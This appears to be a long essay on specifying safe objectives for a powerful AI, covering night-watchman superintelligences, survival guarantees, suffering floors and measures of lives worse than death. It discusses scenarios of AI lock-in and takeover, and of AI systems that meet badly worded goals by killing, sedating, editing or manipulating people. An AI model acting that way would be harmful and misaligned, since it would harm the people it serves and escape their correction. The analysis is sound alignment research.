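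Unsettled space raises the same question about baselines. People get nothing from other galaxies today, so an AI that took them all would leave everyone as well off as they are now. Without the AI, however, their descendants might have lived there. Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, compares early claims on space to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. He thinks people today should regard such a treaty as illegitimate, since its signatories couldn't speak for later generations and didn't know what they were giving up.

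Protecting people's boundaries doesn't by itself protect their sunlight, because the Sun is outside those boundaries. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes Dalrymple's answer, a "night watchman" AI that would score the world by its worst-off citizen, so it couldn't make up for one person's loss by treating everyone else well. The score would count both how badly others violate that person's boundaries and how far the person falls short of "baseline access to natural resources". The second part goes beyond non-interference, because it sets a minimum that each citizen should have.

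Non-interference targets allow an AI to stand by while someone suffers. Turner and colleagues designed their penalty so that it is always zero when the agent does nothing. A passive AI doesn't obstruct a torture victim, because the victim is no worse off with it switched on than with it switched off. A rule against crossing boundaries restrains the AI but not the torturer. Some versions also discourage help. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in either direction, and Krakovna and colleagues note that this can hinder an agent from making desirable changes.

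Doing nothing can also leave people much worse off than they were. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash. The crash is part of the baseline, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee. Similarly, if a society depended on an AI for its food, the AI could stop all deliveries without penalty under the stepwise baseline, because stopping counts as doing nothing. If the baseline were instead the world without the AI, people might have kept their own farms, in which case stopping deliveries would count as harm.

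### Misery the system didn't cause

A defender of non-interference can reply that the target was never meant to end misery, so it shouldn't be faulted for failing to do so. People starved and tortured one another long before anyone built an AI, and a system that stands by adds nothing to that. The target is also a large improvement on the bare survival guarantee, which permits the system itself to imprison people.

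This is a good defence of a system that actually stays out of the way. Turner notes that an AI could be non-obstructive by hiding somewhere, compensating for the little energy it used, and destroying itself when people build a friendly AI. But such an AI would not protect anyone from the next AI. Proposals meant to keep humanity safe usually involve a system that remains in place to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* includes a "Gatekeeper" that interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence. As a result, technological progress is "forever stymied".

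Misery has usually been temporary because something outside the ruler's control could end it. Subjects rebel, neighbours invade, or somebody invents a cure or a better crop. Suppose that a cruel regime has a 2% chance of falling in any given year. It then lasts 50 years on average, and its chance of lasting a century is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If an AI's rules against violence and rival technology cut the yearly chance that the suffering ends to 0.2%, its average duration becomes 500 years and its chance of lasting a century rises to about 82%. The AI hurts nobody directly, but much of the later suffering happens because the AI removed people's means of escaping it.

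Neyman's proposal shows how this could happen without bad intentions. His night watchman is a superintelligence with the narrow job of keeping world peace. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia not to and, if necessary, destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. Unless its rules made an exception, it would use the same methods to stop a coalition that invaded a country to free political prisoners. Dalrymple likewise suggests that a night watchman should defend everyone's boundaries, including those of aggressors.

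Neyman recognizes some of this danger. He wants the watchman to prevent genocide, and he worries about AI-enforced authoritarianism, which he counts as a kind of lock-in. He would also let people amend the watchman's duties or retire it. But amending them would require a consensus of the major powers, one of which might be the government that holds the prisoners. He would leave small crimes such as one-off murders to nation-states, which would do little to protect people whose own state commits them. One commenter on his proposal points out that war is currently the last resort in politics between states, so a lot depends on what would replace it if an AI banned it.

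The reply to the defender therefore applies to a dominant system that blocks change, but it doesn't show that every night watchman is harmful. Wars cause famine and torture too, and a watchman that prevented them might reduce misery overall. Strictly applied, non-obstruction would also forbid a system from taking away a prisoner's hope of rescue, since the prisoner has that hope when the system is off. But the same strictness would stop the system from blocking dangerous technology that people want to build, and from protecting people against a rival AI, because that requires obstructing somebody.

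Political philosophers in the republican tradition argue that a slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because he remains at the master's mercy. An AI that could quickly end a famine but chooses not to has that kind of power over the people who are starving, even if it never interferes with them.

### A duty to intervene

The obvious fix is to require the system to help. Preventing torture would take only a modest addition, because a system that already has to respect people's boundaries can also defend those boundaries against other people, as Dalrymple's watchman would. It would need to distinguish a torturer from a surgeon, but it wouldn't need to measure how well each person's life is going.

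Hunger is harder to address, because someone can starve without anyone crossing a boundary. A duty to feed people needs a threshold for how hungry they must be before the system acts. A duty to end misery in general needs a threshold for how bad a life must be, which is the condition wᵢ ≥ w_min again. Without a threshold, the system would have to act on every hardship it noticed, and would end up protecting people from their own choices.

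Dalrymple accepts that boundaries don't cover everything, and that designers would probably have to specify things like clean air and clean water separately, along with "a tractably small set of other desiderata". An objector in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite set of rules, such as not interfering with others' boundaries, would prevent an AI that followed them from leading humanity into a dystopia.

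Even the boundary rules need some judgment about what harms people. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks which toxins, and how much of them, one person may give another before violating a boundary. Carbon dioxide from someone's breath is presumably acceptable, as is a little alcohol, but a lot of alcohol may not be. The limit depends largely on what the substance does to the recipient.

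Physical limits, such as a maximum of 80 decibels of noise or a minimum daily ration of clean water, are much easier to measure than happiness. They may be the most promising way to keep the welfare standard small. But whoever sets them still chooses them because of what noise and thirst do to people. They also protect people only from the harms they cover. A government that kept its subjects in a quiet bunker with clean air and plenty of water would meet all the limits.

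## When continued existence is worse than death or extinction

Whether life in such a bunker would be better than death is partly an empirical question. Nobody can compare the two from experience, but health economists have for decades asked people how much life they would give up to avoid a bad condition.

### How health economists measure states worse than dead

Health economists often start with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version has five levels of severity for each, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states of health. A *value set* gives each state a number. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on treatments, uses these numbers to judge whether treatments are worth their price. Its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026)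 explains that 0 stands for being dead and 1 for perfect health. A *state worse than dead* has a value below zero.

The numbers usually come from a *time trade-off*. An interviewer describes a state and asks someone to compare ten years in it, followed by death, with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at four years, the state is worth 4/10, or 0.4.

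This doesn't work for a state so bad that the person would rather die at once than spend any time in it. In that case the interviewer puts ten years of full health before the ten bad years, and again offers a shorter healthy life. Suppose the person finds seven healthy years exactly as good as the whole twenty. If v is the value of the state, then

10 + 10v = 7, so v = −0.3

The person would give up three healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones. Nobody can give up more than ten, so the lowest possible score is −1. Someone who would give up all ten to avoid a decade of severe depression gives the same answer as someone who would do so to avoid a decade of torture. The method can identify a state as worse than being dead, but it can't measure the extremes people mean by fates worse than death.

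*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 1,200 British and Northern Irish adults, each of whom valued ten states. The interviews covered 102 states, and a statistical model estimated the values of the rest. The worst possible state was valued at −0.567. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reports that the 3,125 values have a mean of 0.322 and a variance of 0.084. If they followed a bell curve, about 13% would be below zero.

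Earlier value sets give very different shares of health states worse than dead. Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, found that 5.1% of states were worse than dead for the English public, compared with over a third in the value set from the 1990s. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied all three sets to health surveys of about 7,000 adults each and found how many people, rather than states, fall below zero.

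| Value set | Lowest value | States below zero | Adults in England below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, three levels of severity (1990s) | −0.594 | over a third | 1.5% |
| England, five levels (2018) | −0.285 | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| UK, five levels (2026) | −0.567 | about 13% (bell-curve estimate) | 1.2% |

The last two rows use the same people's answers to the questionnaire, so the number of people below a floor at zero would be 70,000 or 120,000 in every ten million adults, depending on which set of valuations the designer picked. The two sets differ most over severe states, mainly because they treat pain differently. An independent review criticised some of the interviews and modelling behind the 2018 set, though the review's findings remain contested. The survey left out everyone in communal establishments, such as care homes, so the true shares are probably higher.

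The people who scored below zero had ticked boxes about their health, and researchers applied other people's valuations to the answers. None of them had said that they would rather be dead. Even the respondents who called their health "very bad" averaged 0.243 on the new UK value set.

The valuations also depend on the circumstances people imagine. In *Does context matter?*, respondents in three countries chose between descriptions of health states. With no further context, the British sample's choices put 12.2% of states below death. The share rose to 24.6% when people imagined that they had three months to live and little support. In Australia it rose from 15.5% to 32.5%, and in Ireland from 5.3% to 14.7%. Captivity might change people's valuations just as much, but the EQ-5D doesn't measure freedom, company or purpose, so a healthy prisoner could score close to 1.

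Small changes in these numbers can change what a health system pays for. The new set gives most severe states higher values than the set from the 1990s did, so extra years in poor health count for more and relief from poor health counts for less. When Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past decisions, the cost of each unit of health gained fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs, which mostly lengthen life. The cost rose by 59% for drugs that treat other conditions without lengthening life. Anyone who scores lives to set a floor against suffering faces the same trade-off, because higher scores for bad lives make bare survival look better.

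### What very ill and paralysed people report

Between July 2015 and March 2016, Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern interviewed 180 patients aged 60 or older at a hospital in Philadelphia. According to The Penn Gazette, the patients had advanced cancers, heart failure or severe lung disease. In *What do hospitalized patients say would be worse than death?*, published by CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Rubin explains that patients rated a series of conditions, one at a time, as worse than death, neither better nor worse, or a little, somewhat or much better.

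HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 68.9% of patients considered losing control of the bladder and bowels as bad as death or worse. The figure was 67.2% for needing a breathing tube to live and 53.9% for needing round-the-clock care. But more than 70% rated using a wheelchair somewhat or much better than death.

These percentages combine "worse than death" with "neither better nor worse", so the share who would strictly prefer death is smaller. The sample was older people at one academic hospital who had agreed to join a trial about medical decisions, and they may think about death differently from people who avoid the subject. Many also had to imagine conditions they had never lived in. Rubin and her co-authors warned that patients might underestimate how well they could adapt, as Daily Briefing's *What's worse than death?* (2016) reports.

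A survey of people with locked-in syndrome suggests how large that underestimate could be. These people are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate only by moving their eyes. Bruno and colleagues (2011) sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Respondents rated their lives from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before the paralysis. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 described themselves as happy, with a median of +3, and 18 as unhappy, with a median of −4. Only 7% wanted euthanasia, although 58% did not want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped.

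That means 72% of those who gave usable answers were happy, but 103 of the 168 members either didn't reply or left out what the researchers needed. The happy share of all members would be 28% if those 103 were all unhappy and 89% if they were all happy. The very depressed may be less likely to answer a questionnaire or join an association, so the true figure is probably below 72%. Many respondents must also have needed a helper to answer, and a carer's presence can discourage complaints. People who had been paralysed for longer tended to be happier, perhaps because they had adapted or because some of the unhappiest had already died.

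The two surveys are compatible because they asked different things. Rubin's patients compared a condition with death, while the French respondents compared their present lives with their own past, so a score of −4 on the French scale doesn't mean someone would rather be dead. But at least 47 people called themselves happy despite having a condition that includes much of what Rubin's patients dreaded, which is hard to reconcile with treating dependence itself as worse than death.

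### Why a floor set from outside is risky

Outsiders, including doctors, often judge a condition more harshly than the people who live with it. In *Surrogate Wars*, Fiester writes about conflicts in which clinicians want to stop treatment and relatives want to continue it. She uses "value-negative existence" for a clinician's judgment that a patient's pain and suffering outweigh any benefit of continuing to live. Some of these patients are in great pain, but others may be permanently unconscious. If the unconscious patients feel nothing, their welfare is arguably zero, and a judgment that they are worse off than dead must rest on something other than suffering, such as dignity.

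In several studies, both doctors and lay people described a persistent vegetative state as "worse than death". *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* cautions that people who say this may just be expressing horror, and may not mean that they would rather be dead or that doctors should withdraw treatment.

A floor based on judgments about which lives are worse than death could harm the people it was meant to protect. Suppose a system scores everyone who needs round-the-clock care below zero (worse than death), cannot cure them, and must ensure that no living person scores below zero. If the survival guarantee covered only the size of the population, the system could meet the requirement by letting them die.

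An alternative is to ask the people concerned, but adaptation makes their answers hard to interpret too. Someone may adapt by finding new things to enjoy, or by giving up hope of things she still lacks. Either could lead her to give the same answer on a satisfaction scale. The mother in Calcutta who took joy in her surviving son was not wrong about her own feelings, but her joy didn't mean she had no need of better housing or medicine.

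The French respondents had one advantage in judging their own lives, because they remembered a different life and their scale referred to it. People born in captivity would have no such memory, so a floor based on reported satisfaction might become easier to meet in the second generation of captives even if their conditions had not improved. Reports are most trustworthy when they come from people who have known another life and can speak without fear. An option to leave would let people act on their own judgment instead of relying on anyone's score.

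### From one life to all of humanity

Extinction ends every life at once and prevents all later ones. If everyone alive would rather be dead, and that would never change, most people would probably agree that a painless extinction would be better. The outcomes in dispute are rarely so simple, because some people may do well while others suffer, and the suffering might end.

One source of disagreement is how to combine many lives. Within a single generation, it makes no difference whether we add up welfare or average it, because the total and the average always have the same sign. The choice can matter once earlier generations are included. Suppose past lives averaged +2 and captives live at +0.4. The captives raise the total but lower the average over everyone who ever lives, so on a strict average view it would have been better if humanity had ended. On the same view, captives living at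 −1 would be better than extinction if past lives had averaged −3, which is a good reason to distrust the view.

People also disagree about whether suffering should count for more than an equal amount of happiness. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper Forethought published in January 2026, uses a thought experiment to suggest that the two behave differently at large scales. A wonderful society doesn't seem ten times better if it is ten times bigger. But if a solar system were full of beings living very long lives in excruciating pain, having ten times as many of them would seem about ten times worse.

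The paper then supposes that somebody can gamble with this hell. With probability p, civilisation comes to a painless end before the hell begins, and otherwise the hell is ten times as large. If ten times the size is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when

10 × (1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.9

(The paper gives the condition as p below 0.1, which seems to swap the two probabilities.) If badness has no lower limit but goodness has an upper one, a future with a hundred billion happy people might already be close to the best possible, while a hell could use the resources of some 10²² star systems. The expected value of human survival would then be negative if the chance of such a hell were greater than about one in 10²². *Beyond Existential Risk* presents this as a difficulty for anyone who caps the value of good futures and still wants to put survival first, not as a recommendation to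 end humanity.

How long an outcome lasts also matters, because each further year adds more good or bad on balance. The chance of recovery matters because recovery could change that balance, but lasting AI control could make it very unlikely. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that an AI system could keep backup copies of itself and check its goals against the original, so it might enforce a constitution indefinitely. According to the paper, such a *lock-in*, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction.

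Philosophers of extinction also disagree about the value of future generations. Some think extinction is bad only because dying out involves pain and early deaths. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has defended a contractualist account on which extinction would not be wrong if it did no involuntary harm to anyone alive. Others think the absence of people afterwards is a further loss, and perhaps the greater one. Derek Parfit held that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity is far smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. Samuel Scheffler adds that most of what people value, such as music and friendship, would vanish with them. David Benatar, by contrast, thinks it would be better if there were no more people, but he wants this to happen through people no longer having children and opposes killing anyone.

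A captive humanity may already have lost much of what Parfit and Scheffler want to preserve. Prisoners can have friends and tell jokes, but they will not explore the galaxy and may not be able to do much science. On these views, captivity mainly preserves the possibility of getting the rest back.

### An invented example in which the verdict flips

Consider a hundred people who represent a captive population. Ninety live at +1 and ten, whom their captors torture, live at −5. Let k be the weight on suffering, so that k = 1 treats it like an equal amount of happiness. The score for one century is

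90 − 50k

Painless extinction scores zero. The captives score +40 at k = 1, which makes survival better than extinction, and −10 at k = 2, which makes it worse. Survival and extinction score the same at k = 1.8.

Now add a second century. With probability r the captives, or their descendants, go free and everyone lives at +3, for a score of 300. Otherwise the second century is like the first. The expected score over both centuries is

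(90 − 50k) + 300r + (1 − r)(90 − 50k)

| Weight on suffering (k) | No chance of recovery | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +80 | +106 | +210 |
| 2 | −20 | +11 | +135 |
| 3 | −120 | −84 | +60 |
| 10 | −820 | −749 | −465 |

At a weight of 2, survival is better than extinction if the chance of recovery is above about 6.5%. At a weight of 3, the chance must be above one in three. At a weight of 10, even certain recovery isn't enough, because the good second century can't make up for the first.

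These thresholds change if the second period lasts for thousands of years, because the first century hardly matters. Survival is then the better bet if the chance of recovery exceeds about 17% at a weight of 3, or about 58% at a weight of 10. But someone who thinks that future people's happiness gives no reason to bring them into existence would not count most of the second period's benefit, and would look mainly at how the present captives fare.

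Even when someone is unsure about the right weight, the largest plausible weight can determine the result. Suppose a person thinks that weights of 1 and 10 are equally likely, and the chance of recovery is 10%. The average of +106 and −749 is about −322, so the larger weight makes the result negative even though it is no more probable. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses a similar problem with comparing moral theories that have no common scale, where the most extreme theory can determine the overall result. Its example concerns extremely good futures, but the same problem arises with extremely bad ones.

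### Futures between very good and worthless

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Dichotomy, the assumption that the future will be either excellent or nearly worthless. Under Dichotomy, permanent captivity and extinction would both count as nearly worthless, so the difference between them would hardly matter and much of this arithmetic would be unnecessary.

The paper's simplest counterexample is a dictator whose rule never ends. The resulting society could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wants. Nothing guarantees that the dictator will discover what is good, or care about it if they do. Different groups might also divide up space, so that some territories flourish while others are full of misery. Defenders of Dichotomy can reply that decent civilisations will improve until nearly all of them are close to the best. That may be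 true of free societies that keep arguing about values, but it is less likely to be true of societies whose institutions can no longer change.

Another of the paper's examples shows why a higher chance of survival isn't always worth having. A world government would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100 and extinction zero, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it 95, so maximising the chance of survival would mean choosing the option with the lower expected value.

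A future can also be a catastrophe without being painful. The paper describes an AI that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans as people have conserved giant pandas. It classifies this as an existential catastrophe even though the species survives. That judgment doesn't depend on the welfare of the conserved humans, who might be fairly comfortable. "Catastrophe" here means the loss of nearly everything humanity could have become, which can happen even if people's lives are well worth living, so the label doesn't imply that extinction would be better.

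### How different moral views rank the outcomes

Three outcomes illustrate the differences. In the first, a hundred people live in safe captivity at +1. In the second, ninety live at +1 and ten at −5, as in the invented example. The third is painless extinction. Suppose that none of these outcomes affects anyone else and that the captives have no chance of recovery.

| View | Best | Second | Worst |
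|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian | Safe captivity | Mixed population | Extinction |
| Suffering-focused, with a weight of 3 | Safe captivity | Extinction | Mixed population |
| Suffering-focused, counting only suffering | Extinction | Safe captivity | Mixed population |
| Person-centred | Safe captivity | Disputed | Disputed |

A classical utilitarian adds up happiness and suffering at equal weight, which gives +100, +40 and 0. The ranking would stay the same if the captors tortured sixteen people, leaving each at −5, and the other eighty-four lived at +1, since the total would be +4, which is still above 0. Many people would find it hard to accept the torture of even one person so that the others could survive.

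A classical utilitarian who cares about the far future may also see little difference between the three outcomes. A free humanity could be so much larger and happier that losing it matters far more than what happens to the last hundred people. If captivity has some chance of ending, the same reasoning strongly favours keeping people alive.

Suffering-focused views differ on which outcomes are worse than extinction. With a weight of 3 on suffering, the mixed population scores −60 and ranks below extinction, while safe captivity still scores +100. Someone who counts only suffering prefers extinction to both, because even comfortable captives have some bad days. Critics object that this view implies it would be better for an almost perfect world to end painlessly than to continue. Its defenders can reply that ranking an empty world higher doesn't make it permissible to kill people to produce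 one.

On a person-centred view, we compare outcomes by how they affect particular people and what each of them could object to. The comfortable captives would lose lives worth living if they died, so safe captivity ranks first. In the mixed population, a victim who lives at −5 has a stronger objection to survival than any one of the others has to death. If only the strongest individual objection counts, extinction is better than survival. If numbers count as well, we must also weigh the ninety people who lose by extinction against the ten who gain. Many people who hold such views would refuse to rank the two outcomes, because they think nobody may kill ninety people to help ten.

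All four views in the table rank safe captivity above the mixed population. Each therefore implies that a floor lifting the ten victims from −5 to +1 would be an improvement, whatever the view implies about extinction. The views differ on what a system should do when it can't meet the floor. In that case, a survival guarantee requires the system to keep people alive, however badly they live.

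## Possible wordings of an anti-suffering floor and how each fails

A floor cannot stand alone, because a system with no survival guarantee could satisfy it by killing everyone painlessly.

Philosophers noticed this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Karl Popper proposed that ethics should aim for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. In 1958, R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* with the example of a ruler whose weapon can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so Popper's principle would require the ruler to use the weapon to prevent that suffering. Knutsson notes that Ingemar Hedenius had made this argument in Swedish in 1955, as an objection to his own view that no amount of good can make up for some evils.

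*Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* explains that Popper proposed the principle as one of three practical principles for public policy. The other two were to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. A ruler who blew up the world would presumably count as a tyrant. But Smart thought the case against tyranny rested on the misery it causes in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer after the weapon was used.

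A floor is less demanding than Popper's principle, because it requires nothing more once everyone is above it. But in the invented example with three prices, death would still be the cheapest way to meet a floor that has no survival guarantee, because it costs nothing.

*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) gives similar examples of well-meant goals that go wrong. A system that has to make all people happy could kill everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy. One that has to make everyone flourish could secretly kill people until the few left were all flourishing. A guarantee that the species survives would not prevent the secret killings, so the guarantee has to cover each person now alive.

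A survival guarantee without a floor could keep people alive but leave them suffering. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* offers a future AI selfish reasons to preserve humanity, and one commenter worried that such arguments trade a risk of extinction for a risk of suffering.

A system required to keep everyone alive and above the floor could permanently sedate them, or edit their minds so that nothing distressed them. Whether either meets the requirement depends on how the floor defines a bad life.

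### Six test cases

Everyone survives in all six cases. In the sedated vault, people are kept permanently unconscious. In the comfortable enclosure, they have good food, company and medicine but can't leave. In the covert experiments, the system studies people without telling them. In the edited population, it has altered people's minds without asking, so that they are content with whatever they get. In the fifth case, the system harms nobody, but people torment one another. The last case is ordinary hardship that people choose, such as childbirth or a marathon.

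A good floor would allow the chosen hardship and forbid the rest. Whether it should forbid the enclosure is debatable, since some people would find a safe and comfortable life there well worth living.

### A cap on pain and distress

The simplest wording is that nobody may ever feel pain or distress above a set level. It directly addresses the floor's purpose and needs no theory of what makes a life good. That is an advantage because, as Smart conceded, people agree more readily on evils than on goods.

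The cap on suffering rules out torment, but the sedated and edited populations fully satisfy it. It also permits confinement and secret experiments, as long as the system keeps people comfortable.

It also forbids too much. Childbirth and marathons can hurt a great deal, so the system would have to numb every mother and stop every runner. Averaging pain over time might seem to solve this. Suppose pain runs from 0 to 10. Twelve hours of labour at 9 adds about 0.012 to a woman's average for the year:

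9 × 12 / 8,760 ≈ 0.012

An hour of torture every day at the same level adds 0.375 to the yearly average. A cap of 0.1 would therefore allow the birth and forbid the daily torture, but it would also allow one twelve-hour torture session, which adds exactly as much as the birth. The two differ because the mother may have accepted the pain for the sake of the child, and no measure of intensity or duration includes that.

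A cap on the total pain in a lifetime would be worse. Smart remarked that the toothache and illness ahead of a man usually far outweigh the brief misery of being stabbed in the back, so killing him would usually reduce his lifetime pain. The survival guarantee rules out killing, but the system could still meet the cap by sedating people early in life.

Someone would also have to decide how much pain is too much. Prosecutors and judges have found "severe pain or suffering" hard to interpret, even with a victim in front of them, so the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *The Element of Severe Pain in the Definition of Torture* (2021) offers them guidance.

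### Consent on reflection

Another wording forbids the system from keeping anyone in a condition they would refuse if they were better informed and had time to think. Each person then sets their own floor, so no outsider has to score their life. A runner can accept pain, a patient can accept surgery, and a monk can accept a cell that a surfer would find unbearable.

*The Nuremberg Code* (1949), a set of ten rules from the war crimes trials for experiments on people, has a demanding consent rule. Subjects must be legally able to consent and free from force, fraud and deceit. They must know the nature, length and purpose of the experiment and its likely effects on their health. Covert experiments fail this test, and so does the sedated vault unless people agreed to it beforehand.

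The Code requires actual consent, which a capable system could get by manipulating people. "On reflection" refers to hypothetical consent, meaning what someone would say under better conditions. The system would have to predict that answer, and it might predict that people would accept the vault if they thought about it for long enough.

Editing is harder still, because an edited person may sincerely approve of the edit. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what an AI should do for someone whose preferences it can change. In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He doesn't want them, so he would score the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure at +100. Over H steps, the total is

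−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

This is positive whenever H is greater than 2, so a system that judges each step by Bob's preferences at that step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. An AI that edits people to like their vault does the same thing on a larger scale.

If the system instead goes by people's original preferences, it has no reason to edit people into approving of the vault. But those preferences can be bad guides too. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts talking to a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that serves his original preferences might encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

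Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve. Each could either lead the AI to influence people in undesirable ways or make it so cautious that in many settings it should do nothing, which would serve people already in agony poorly. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. That gives more hope for a floor than for full alignment, since a floor needs only an acceptable answer.

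A consent rule can also require too much. Someone might refuse, even on reflection, to live in a world that contains people of another religion. A torturer might refuse any restraint, while his victim refuses the torture. A patient with an incurable illness may refuse both the illness and death, and then the system can't comply. The rule therefore has to specify which conditions a person may veto. Limiting the veto to what happens to one's own body, mind and freedom of movement would help, but the rule would then start to rely on a list of what is protected.

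### A list of forbidden treatments

Lawyers have been writing such lists for decades. A list does not require anyone to measure happiness or predict what people would say after long reflection, and it can be based on real cases of abuse.

The United Nations' *Convention Against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering intentionally inflicted for a purpose such as punishment, intimidation or getting a confession. The definition applies only if a public official inflicts, instigates or acquiesces in the pain or suffering, and it excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions. The Convention permits no exceptions to its ban on torture, even in wartime, and also requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture.

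The drafters had cruel governments in mind, and their definition would leave large gaps if a designer copied it into an AI's instructions. A system that stores people in misery to save resources doesn't intend their pain, and it may not count as a public official. If it or its owners write the laws, they can make almost any suffering a lawful sanction.

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights is broader. It bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment in a single sentence, and leaves judges to decide what those words cover. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), ill-treatment must reach a minimum level of severity, which depends on how long it lasted, its physical and mental effects and, in some cases, the victim's age, sex and health. The Court may also consider the purpose of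 the treatment, the surrounding circumstances and the victim's vulnerability. Torture differs from the lesser categories mainly in how intense the suffering was, though torture also has a purpose.

| The Court's finding | Examples |
|---|---|
| Torture | Police hung a man by his arms, tied behind his back, to make him confess |
| Inhuman treatment | Police threatened a suspect with torture; security forces destroyed villagers' homes |
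| Degrading treatment | A severely disabled prisoner was dangerously cold and could barely use the toilet |
| Not severe enough for Article 3 | A waste plant caused a nuisance near someone's home; stray dogs attacked a person after officials failed to control them |

(The Court found that the waste plant and the dogs breached another article, on private life.)

The threshold is much lower for people in custody. Mavronicola's *Bouyid v Belgium* discusses a 2015 case in which police slapped two people in custody, one of them a minor, once each. The Court held that any police conduct that diminishes the dignity of a person in their custody violates Article 3. If an AI controlled everyone's food, doors and laws, all of humanity would arguably be in custody, and the stricter standard would be the right one to copy.

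The threshold can also change. The Court expects standards to rise, so it may class as torture what it once called inhuman treatment. Governments may try to raise the threshold instead. In May 2026, according to the Council of Europe, foreign ministers from its 46 member states adopted a declaration on how they understand the European Convention, especially in migration cases. Euronews (2026) reports that the text keeps the ban absolute but calls the minimum level of severity relative, as the Court does. A critic at Verfassungsblog (2026) objects to the declaration's statement that only "very exceptional" cases should meet the threshold for inhuman or degrading treatment, and to governments now pronouncing on what the right means.

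People can narrow an absolute ban by reinterpreting the word "severe", without making any exception to it. An AI that interpreted its own list could do the same, and so could its owners.

Article 3 does better than a non-interference target when people torment one another, because an AI with the duties it gives states would have to act. States must have laws against such abuse, investigate credible complaints and, in certain cases, take practical steps to protect particular people. The Court ruled against Russia over prisons where inmates had for years humiliated and abused a caste of "outcasts".

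But the treaties cover mistreatment their drafters could imagine. Nobody wrote a rule against putting the whole population to sleep or making prisoners love their prison. A judge might well call either one degrading, or compare it to forced psychiatric treatment, but an AI that follows only the letter of its list needn't draw either conclusion. The comfortable enclosure might also be allowed, because the Court's examples of unlawful detention mostly involve squalor, isolation or abuse. A faulty system could also learn from a detailed list exactly what people dread, which is the danger Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

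### A right to leave

The last wording gives everyone the right to leave their situation or end their life. It doesn't require anyone to measure welfare, and in principle nobody who understands the option and can use it will remain in a life they consider worse than death. The Nuremberg Code includes a limited version of this right, which lets a subject end an experiment once continuing seems impossible to them.

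Small children and people with advanced dementia can't use such a right. If parents decide for their children, a cruel parent can keep a child in misery. If the system decides, it needs its own standard for what counts as a bad life.

Other people may also pressure someone to die or to stay alive. A torturer can threaten to hurt the victim's family if the victim chooses to die. The system itself may also apply the pressure. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023), which argues for training AI systems never to do certain things, warns that a badly worded ban on killing could lead an AI to make people so miserable that they kill themselves. A right to die would make this easier. If voluntary deaths don't count against the survival guarantee, every suicide leaves the system with one fewer person to support.

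Another difficulty is that despair can pass. Most of the paralysed people who answered the French survey were happy, which shows that a state many people dread can become bearable. Suppose 1,000 people ask to die, and 900 would change their minds within a month. Letting them all die at once would lose 900 lives that people would have wanted to keep, but making everyone wait would condemn the other 100 to another month of suffering, or of torture if someone is torturing them. A better rule would end the torture during the wait, but that requires the system to recognise torture.

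A right to leave without dying avoids some of these problems, but people need somewhere to go. If the only place outside is a desert, or a planet that the system has stripped for materials, people who leave would probably die there. The right must therefore include a decent standard of living outside, and specifying that standard means writing another floor.

The right to die also conflicts with a guarantee to keep people alive. Legalblog.ie's *Maltreatment Issues* says the European Court does not in principle regard force-feeding as inhuman or degrading if it saves the life of a detainee who knowingly refuses food. The state must show that it is medically necessary, follow proper procedures and avoid excessively harsh methods. The Court's guide lists a case in which officials used handcuffs and a mouth-widener on a hunger striker without medical need, and the Court called it torture. An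 AI bound to prevent every death could argue that force is always medically necessary. Designers would have to exempt voluntary deaths from the guarantee, and then find a way to stop the system from encouraging them.

### The same six cases under each wording

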